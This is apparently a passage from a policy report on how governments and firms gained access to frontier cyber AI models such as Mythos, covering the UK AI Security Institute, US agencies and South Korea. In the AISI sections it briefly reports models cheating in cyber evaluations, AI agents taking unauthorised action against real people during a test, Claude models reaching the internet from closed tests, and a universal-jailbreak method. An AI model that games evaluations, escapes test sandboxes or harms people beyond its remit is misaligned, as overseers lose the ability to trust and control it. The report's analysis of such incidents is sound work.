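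Restricting access to a short list does not remove the danger, since outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor. OpenAI still relies partly on judgement rather than objective tests. It considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems to require the sort of decision it said it wanted to avoid.

OpenAI has also become more cautious as its models have improved. In August it delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue users now get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group. Anthropic widened access in October, when it opened Mythos to applications. By December both companies took applications from most defenders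 and reserved the most dangerous work for a few.

The argument for broad access is therefore most convincing for the general model with relaxed filters. Access to that model was very useful in May, when GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, because a country that Anthropic had not given access to Mythos Preview could get similar capability from OpenAI if it could tolerate more refusals.

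### A water utility applies

Suppose that in June 2026 a water company serving three million people in a country of ten million wants to check the billing software it wrote and the settings of the computers that control its pumps.

Glasswing had no ordinary application form for such a company. It could write to Anthropic to ask for access, but it would fall far short of Anthropic's guideline of 100 million people affected. If the maker of its pump controllers were a member, the company might still receive fixes for those controllers, but not for its billing software or its own settings.

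OpenAI would at least consider the company. An administrator would describe the work, provide evidence of identity and attest that staff use phishing-resistant logins. If OpenAI approved the application, the engineers could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to review their own code, investigate suspicious activity and check patches. They would need the controller maker's permission to examine software that the utility was not already authorised to test. Staging an attack on a test copy of the pump system would probably require GPT-5.5-Cyber, which needed separate approval.

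A small utility with nobody free to do this could hire a security firm from OpenAI's partner programme, such as Capgemini or NCC Group. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firm uses the model on the customer's behalf, and the customer never gets direct access. The national cyber agency could not lend the utility its account, because OpenAI forbids approved users to share access with outsiders. The agency could presumably test the utility's systems itself with the utility's written permission.

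Money is the other difficulty. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, with water utilities among the first to receive it. OpenAI started with the United States and intended to include partner countries within weeks. An American water company would have got help sooner than this one, even if their needs were identical.

From October the utility could also apply to Anthropic. OpenAI's open application process let it apply roughly four months sooner, a large part of the six to twelve months that Anthropic expected its lead to last.

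### Google's Fairwind Program

Google offers foreign governments something comparable, but it started later. In July it reserved a cyber model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners without publishing how it would choose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. It then launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The programme is open to governments, national cyber agencies and infrastructure operators, and had more than 650 partners by late October, according to KIberblick's German report *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so a ministry that uses another cloud provider may first have to become a customer. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* include a background check on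 the applicant organisation's security history and ethical record, and allow only its internal security teams to use the cyber model. Members can get new models before the public, though sometimes only shortly before. Gemini 4 Argon went first to vetted defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, and to everyone about two weeks later. Google has also offered Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

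## The UK AI Security Institute: access for a government evaluator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, apparently before any other government body outside the United States. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes AISI as one of the first non-American organisations to test the model. Anthropic gave AISI access only for evaluation.

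### Why Anthropic let the institute in

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and no British law obliged Anthropic to hand over the model. AISI had spent more than two years building its relationships with the two companies. It began pre-release testing of models in the winter of 2023–24. It studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

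In April 2024 the institute also agreed with its American counterpart to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. By the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The cooperation continued after the American institute changed its name, and in July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agreement did not bind companies, but it probably reassured Anthropic that the US government already trusted the British testers.

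AISI is large for a body of its kind. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers. That spring it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. By February 2026 a research fund it runs with partners had reached £27 million, though this money pays for outside projects on keeping AI systems under control. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

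In return, a developer gets skilled attackers to test its safeguards. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and early versions of its safeguards. The researchers looked for ways round the safeguards, and Anthropic used what they found to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many requests. It worked even on the best-defended systems. A company about to sell a dangerous model would much rather learn of such a method from a friendly government than from criminals.

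The institute can also back up a company's claims. Bruce Schneier complained in May that the public had to take Anthropic's word for Glasswing's results. AISI could independently confirm that the model was unusually good at attacks, though it could not say how many flaws Glasswing's partners had fixed.

AISI also works with developers other than Anthropic. It signed a new research MOU with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

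### What the institute found

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. One was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5 presumably comes from different tasks or runs, and the difference is too small to matter much.

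Each of these exercises tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains many steps together across several machines. AISI therefore also tested the model on its cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further.

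A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed both ranges.

| Model | Full attacks on The Last Ones | Full attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
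| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, version tested first | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI had privileged access but first tested an out-of-date, weaker version of Mythos. Glasswing's members received the stronger version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and the weaker one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. AISI's first published figures, from April, therefore seem to have understated what American companies were already using.

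In another respect, the figures probably overstate the model's ability, because the ranges had no human defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July the institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to treat the scores as approximate.

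### From test results to British systems

Governments can use results like these to plan. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI needed harder tests to find the model's limit.

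AISI has also estimated how long defenders' head start will last. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months was about rival companies in general, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but by either estimate a government has months rather than years to repair its systems.

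The tests don't repair any systems. AISI ran the model on networks it had built for the purpose, whereas finding a flaw in a hospital's booking system would require someone with authority over that system to run the model on its code. AISI's engineers have done a little defensive work, using advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's research platform, but this helped to secure only AISI.

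AISI's findings reach other British organisations mostly as general advice. AISI says it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes guidance for businesses, including on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. The April evaluation recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, and pointed readers to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that the science department and the Cabinet Office then cited the evaluation in an open letter to business leaders.

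The advice is sound, but security agencies were giving much the same advice before Mythos existed. A hospital manager who read the letter would learn that the threat had grown, but not which of the hospital's programs was vulnerable. Financial authorities had a similar problem. In April, the Governor of the Bank of England said that Anthropic's model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, cited in Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). A success rate on a simulated network could support the governor's warning, but the Bank could not use it to decide which payment system to fix first. AISI may well give the NCSC more detailed findings in private, but the public record contains only general advice.

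### The missing model

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. TNW, relaying the report, said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did receive it. An insider also told Techzine that AISI had not received the model. Officials in London feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

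AISI most likely did not get Mythos 5.1 because of the general restriction on foreigners, since the model was open only to selected American organisations until October. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 that same month and did not get 5.1 either. A dispute with AISI alone would have given Anthropic no reason to withhold the model from ENISA. But AISI had previously received models that ordinary foreign customers could not use, so even a general restriction meant that it lost its special status for this release.

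An accident at the institute may also have contributed. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off, to see what an attacker could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. During a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It did not resume most of this work until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, AISI probably could not have run its full set of cyber tests anyway.

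This explanation is weaker, and no press report gives it as Anthropic's reason. The pause did not stop AISI from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had also just published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during supposedly closed tests, so it was in a poor position to object.

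AISI could presumably still study the public version, Fable 5.1, like any other customer, but it lost the chance to test the model with looser filters before launch, while Anthropic could still change the safeguards. Companies were in some ways better placed. Anthropic noted at the launch that the capabilities of Mythos 5.1 also powered Claude Security, which was open to all its enterprise customers, so a British firm with an enterprise contract could apparently benefit from a model that its own government's testers had not examined.

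Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years, TNW reported. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", so governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law might work on a company that preferred not to cooperate, but it would do little if the US government forbade the company to send the model abroad. A developer could also respond by releasing its models late in Britain, or not at all.

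So far the gap looks like an exception. AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the contents list of the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. The list shows a section on AISI's work in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Cyber skills have a separate chapter. AISI therefore clearly regained evaluation access, but it is less clear whether it could repeat the hacking tests it ran in April. Since Anthropic never explained the gap, the institute cannot know whether it will happen again.

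### What institutes share with each other

Most countries have no institute with AISI's access, so they would benefit if AISI could share what it learns. The obvious forum is the international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In October 2025 the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy and that Britain was about to take over leadership of the network.

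The new name fairly describes the work. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. A year later they met in Seoul to continue agreeing on good practice in evaluation, according to AISI. Common methods make it easier to compare a Korean result with a British one, but members still need developers to give them access to the models.

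Britain's agreements with single countries are similar. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers evaluation methods and research findings. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada that dates from 2024. The two countries will work on common security standards and regularly exchange information on the capabilities and risks of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, which belong to an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

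The commitments on testing are vaguer. Britain and Canada are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not mention sharing access to models, as the 2024 agreement with the United States did. The omission is understandable, because AISI gets its access from companies and probably could not extend it to Canada without their consent.

Whether one institute's access can replace another's depends on what the second country needs. If it wants to know how dangerous a model is, a British test serves it nearly as well as one of its own. AISI publishes its main results, so officials in Ottawa could read the 73% figure as soon as London businesses could. Ten countries repeating the same expensive test would also waste scarce experts' time.

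There is still a good case for having more than one tester. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 in a CAISI test of building working exploits. In AISI's first results, the two models were almost level. The tests differed, and the versions of Mythos Preview may have differed too. In May, a government deciding whether OpenAI's model was an adequate substitute for Anthropic's could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which institute's results it used.

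A country cannot use another country's evaluation access to repair its own systems. The Korea AI Safety Institute and the European Commission's AI Office could learn from the UK institute's results, but neither could use the UK institute's access to scan a Korean bank or a European power grid. To do that, each needed its own arrangement with a developer.

Relying on one institute also means that when it lacks access to a model, every country that depends on its published tests goes without them, as happened with Mythos 5.1. More reliance on AISI might make such gaps more likely. If McBride is right about Washington, American officials could come to see a British-led network as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and their suspicion would grow as governments relied more on AISI's early access.

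## The United States: White House objections and late access for its own agencies

In April 2026 the US government wanted more access to Claude Mythos Preview for itself, but did not want Anthropic to share it much more widely. On 17 April the White House described a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "productive and constructive". The administration was seeking wider access to the model at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). On 29 April an official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to about 70 more companies and organisations.

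### The objection to a larger Glasswing

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, which would have taken Project Glasswing from about 50 members to 120. The public learned of the objection from the Wall Street Journal and from an anonymous official whom Lowenkron and Anderson cited in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

Officials worried about misuse and computing power. Unauthorised use of the model, which had begun on launch day, made the government more anxious about adding users, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. They feared that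 more members would slow the model down for government users such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps to protect military networks. Anthropic told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

Officials probably overrated the computing problem. On 2 June, less than five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. The expansion isn't conclusive evidence, because the new members had to meet security requirements before starting, so demand for computing would have grown gradually. Neither side has explained publicly whether the White House dropped its objection or Anthropic went ahead without its consent. The first seems more likely, given the talks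 Anthropic described.

### Consent without a published rule

Anthropic told foreign governments that they needed Washington's consent too. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cited one person familiar with the talks, who said a final decision would probably require US approval. Quartz, citing CNBC, described Anthropic's position more firmly, reporting that Washington had to clear any foreign government's access beforehand. The Commission therefore began negotiating with the US administration as well, DigitalToday reported.

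No published government rule required this. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), who work on AI law and policy, explained in May why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. Export-control law gives the government more power over foreign users than over domestic releases, but the Commerce Department did not apply it to Anthropic's models until its order of 12 June.

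OpenAI's conduct also suggests that no general rule existed. In May it gave dozens of European companies access to GPT-5.5, a comparable model, and no White House objection became public, though OpenAI may have cleared the access privately. Still, a general law on dangerous cyber models should have applied to both companies.

Anthropic had good reasons to ask for consent anyway. It was fighting the government in court while hoping to win back government business, and officials could turn a request into a binding order, as they did in June. It may also have blamed Washington for a delay that had other causes. The EU could not easily check whether Washington was responsible, because there was no written rule to consult and no office it could apply to.

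*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the White House's failure to adopt even a voluntary procedure and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called this kind of informal control "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to begin, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China.

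Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its expansion. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may give the government a powerful cyber model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after a classified test |
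| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches |
| CISA | Issue security directives for civilian agencies, and help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate |
| Commerce, through the standards body NIST | Advise on the test and the voluntary scheme |

The Treasury's role puzzled Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought it might reflect the influence of its secretary, Scott Bessent, over AI policy. The department was also involved in Japan's admission. But it had not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so even the American scheme might run short of resources.

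Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump wrote that the section on new models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under separate powers.

### The supply-chain dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military use of Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and three days later a Pentagon official ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates. Trump also told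 all federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but a judge in San Francisco blocked that ban in late March. MeriTalk reported that from April Anthropic could therefore work for other agencies but could not take Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon had issued designations under two separate laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a judge ruled against one designation in August, but ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the other on 25 September.

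### CISA: nine weeks without full access

CISA defends civilian federal networks, so it had an obvious use for Mythos. The courts had left civilian agencies free to work with Anthropic. But Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that on 10 June, nine weeks after the launch, technology leaders at federal agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks. The next day, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered having CISA scan other agencies' networks.

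CISA may already have had the model by then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the agency got full access about a week before 17 June but still had no clear guidance. CISA apparently did not have full access on 2 June, when Trump gave it the task of helping hospitals and local utilities to get such models.

By early July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code repositories, three people told Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). The agency had waited nine weeks for full access, then started using Mythos less than four weeks after getting it. The lack of a White House decision seems to have delayed the agency more than any shortage of money or technical skill.

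Britain's AI Security Institute and private companies such as Cloudflare had used the model well before then, so even US government agencies were not guaranteed early access.

CISA's position remained uncertain in the autumn. The White House left it out of public discussions of a new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA already deals with those operators, so a foreign cyber agency looking for its American counterpart in these programmes would find it outside the task force the White House was promoting.

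### The NSA: early access, then a partial loss

The NSA had Mythos much earlier than CISA and was using it by the end of April. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had ordered its staff in March to stop using Anthropic's products by early September. The government was defending in court its decision to treat Claude as a security risk while the NSA was using Mythos, a more powerful Claude model.

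On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Less than three weeks later, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to White House restrictions. The supply-chain dispute was still going on at the time.

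It is hard to say how much the dispute contributed to the NSA's loss of access. Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for all customers after the order of 12 June, which could have interrupted the NSA's work even if the Pentagon had been on good terms with the company. The loss was partial and concerned the newer model, so it does not show that the NSA stopped using Mythos altogether.

### CAISI: a tester with little say over membership

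CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, is part of NIST. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major new models for evaluation before and after public release. More developers had signed testing agreements by May 2026. The companies grant this access voluntarily.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements do not provide for publication of the tests and did not originally cover every leading developer. CAISI may also have too few staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether it could review every model during the 90-day window they discussed in May, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Trump's final order shortened the window to 30 days, which makes the work harder.

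Trump also gave the NSA's director the most important decision, which is which models fall under the scheme. NIST is only one of several bodies that the lead departments consult. This matters to other countries because CAISI can run joint tests with testing institutes abroad and publish the results, as it has with Britain's, while the NSA's test is classified. Officials may share the NSA's assessments with developers and researchers where they see fit, but foreign governments have no right to see them.

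A country whose AI safety institute has a good relationship with CAISI has a partner for testing. CAISI does not repair government networks or decide who joins Glasswing, so it cannot approve the country's application to use Mythos.

Frazier and Ball proposed giving CAISI a larger role. Developers would show it models with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could find threats and coordinate a response. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a compulsory system, argued that this would need no new law. The proposal would not settle which foreign bodies may take part, but those bodies would at least know which office was examining the model.

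### For and against government control

After the April leak, officials had reason to fear that an adversary might get the model too. Stanciuc mentions reports that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test. Officials who knew of such flaws would want to fix them before many other people had the same tool. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in June that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

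But this argument does not explain why CISA waited until June. If the government wanted to protect its own systems first, it should have given its defenders the model quickly and told them how to use it. It also had to weigh the risk of a leak against the flaws that the excluded organisations would have found. Frazier and Rozenshtein pointed out that companies and agencies outside the chosen group may be less prepared when attackers get similar tools. Officials who help choose the group can also favour some firms over others. When Anthropic disabled its newest models in June, security teams in the United States were frustrated as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

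Allies found the delay harder to plan around because they did not know what would end it. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of eurozone finance ministers, said in May that Europe had to seek "channels of communication with the U.S." European banks wanted to check their own systems, and delaying those checks could also hurt Americans, because banks on both sides of the Atlantic depend on one another's payment systems. Critics cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that unpredictable restrictions could push governments and businesses towards Chinese models that seem easier to get.

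There is a strong case for some government review, because a developer cannot judge every foreign security risk as well as an intelligence service can. There is much less reason to keep the criteria secret, since the government could tell allies what security standards it expects and how long a decision should take without revealing how it tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The rules for foreign participants

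Trump's executive order does not mention foreign participants. The White House completed the voluntary framework by early August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only companies taking part would see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. A few weeks earlier, an Anthropic representative had told members of the European Parliament that the company was still working with the US government on a sustainable framework for customers and governments abroad, IAPP reported.

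In November the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access to advanced American chips and servers. It requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does not set up a procedure for approving foreign organisations, such as a Canadian cyber agency, that want to use Mythos.

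Anthropic runs the clearest procedure open to foreign agencies. Since October, they have been able to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, in which only the top tier involves a US government review. The government has not published its standards for reviewing foreign applicants or a way to appeal.

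## South Korea: a missing agreement and the choice of agency

South Korea's national cyber agency, KISA, joined Project Glasswing eight weeks after the programme began. The science ministry confirmed on 3 June 2026 that KISA had access to Claude Mythos. In April the science minister had planned to join through the Korea AI Safety Institute instead, and in May the institute's head said the country would first have to sign an MOU with Anthropic. The ministry signed the MOU two weeks after KISA joined.

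### Demands in the National Assembly

On 28 April the National Assembly's science committee questioned the ministry about Mythos. Asia Business Daily reported that committee member Lee Haemin called access urgent and complained that Britain had obtained it through its AI Security Institute while South Korea, which wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, was still outside Glasswing. Lee Juhee of the Democratic Party wanted a national strategy with a dedicated body, a budget and trained staff. There was also criticism that the government's longer-term plan for security technology would not start until after 2027.

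Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that the ministry was asking about membership and that the next budget would have to reflect the need for stronger security. Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote on social media the same day that the government would look closely at joining, with the AI Safety Institute at the centre of the effort, according to DigitalToday.

Bae's plan resembled the British arrangement and would have had the same limitation, because evaluation access would not have let the institute scan a Korean phone network. Lee Haemin's comparison did not distinguish evaluation access from defensive access, and the minister's plan may not have either.

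### Making do with public models

The ministry acted without waiting for Anthropic. On 14 April it asked security chiefs at about 30,000 companies to check their defences, and on 30 April it sent out guidance that included rules for chief executives, DigitalToday reported. It also promised security consulting for small and medium-sized firms.

Officials tested the models they could get. Bae wrote in April that an assessment of recent models had shown that a user could find flaws and put together attack scenarios through prompts alone. In May the ministry planned to share with Korean experts the flaws it found in simulated attacks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to any customer. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, but Claude Security's customers found it useful for fixing flaws. Some Korean companies had also joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

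South Korea's own network separation rules were an obstacle for banks. They require financial firms to keep internal systems apart from outside networks, which makes it hard to use a model on an American company's servers to test a bank's core software. The Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, eased the rules for qualifying firms, on condition that they met substitute security requirements and told the government what they had learned from their tests about attacks and defences. It planned to screen about ten firms by June or July, in the first of three rounds. A bank that Anthropic admitted to Glasswing would presumably have needed this permission as well.

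Many in the industry still wanted membership, largely for the information members might have. Lee Sang-geun, who directs an AI security institute at Korea University, told a parliamentary research forum that South Korea had to join to overcome an "information asymmetry", according to Herald Business. This concern eased slightly in May, when Anthropic relaxed its ban on sharing findings.

### The meeting of 11 May

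An Anthropic delegation that included Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global policy, met the Korean government on 11 May. The science ministry brought both candidates for membership, KISA and the AI Safety Institute. Kim Myuhng-joo, the AI Safety Institute's head, and Oh Jin-young, a director at KISA, attended. Diplomats, the National Intelligence Service, the financial regulator and the Financial Security Institute also took part.

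The ministry reportedly told Anthropic that it wanted broad cooperation, including Glasswing, and proposed that Korean companies and institutions work with the company on cybersecurity. It also asked for information that would help it prepare for flaws before they became public. Anthropic could have met this second request without giving anyone in Seoul the model, since a cyber agency that knows a serious patch is coming can warn operators to have staff ready. Handling such warnings fits KISA's work much better than the institute's.

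South Korea had something to offer in return. A ministry official told DigitalToday that foreign companies were very interested in how the country would apply its AI Basic Act, a comprehensive AI law that followed the EU's, and that South Korea had offered to "contribute in this process". The two sides discussed how to implement the law and how the institute might work with Anthropic. It is unclear whether this helped. Anthropic had commercial reasons to want good relations with a government that was about to regulate it, but the obstacles people were discussing that week did not concern the law.

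### The missing MOU

DigitalToday named two obstacles after the meeting: the White House's objection to a larger Glasswing, and the lack of an MOU. Kim was sceptical that an MOU would be enough, because Japan and Canada had signed MOUs with Anthropic and still could not take part. But he said that South Korea had "to clear even the MOU hurdle first".

He was right that an agreement was not enough. Japan's AI Safety Institute had signed its memorandum on 29 October 2025, more than five months before Glasswing existed. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information and good practice on evaluating a model's capabilities, limits and risks. This would help a testing institute, but it gave nobody in Japan permission to use a model on Japanese networks. Australia's government signed an agreement in April 2026 and also had no access in mid-May, when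 the British institute was the only body outside the United States that did, according to DigitalToday.

| Country | Agreement with Anthropic | Access to Mythos in mid-May | After the expansion of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | October 2025 | None | On the press list of member countries |
| Australia | April 2026 | None | On the press list |
| Canada | Before mid-May, according to Kim | None | On the press list |
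| South Korea | 17 June 2026 | None | KISA in by 3 June |

South Korea's entry into the programme shows that an MOU was not necessary either. Joyce Lee of Reuters reported on 3 June that the ministry had confirmed KISA's access. The ministry announced the signing of the MOU on 17 June, according to DigitalToday, and Anthropic (2026) added it to its notice a day later. The two sides had been discussing an agreement since February, so Anthropic may have considered it practically settled when it admitted KISA. But in that case the deciding factor was a friendly relationship, which Seoul already had in May, when it was still outside the programme.

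Anthropic expanded the programme between 11 May and 3 June. Until then it was apparently admitting no new foreign members, with or without an MOU. Japan, Australia, Canada and South Korea then all appeared on the list of member countries at once. The expansion also seems to have needed Washington's agreement. The US government approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had submitted, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. That approval probably did more to get KISA admitted than any document the Korean ministry could have signed.

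Korean officials still had reasons to focus on the MOU. They had wanted one since before Mythos appeared, and they could negotiate it directly with Anthropic, while they had little influence over the White House.

### The delayed office

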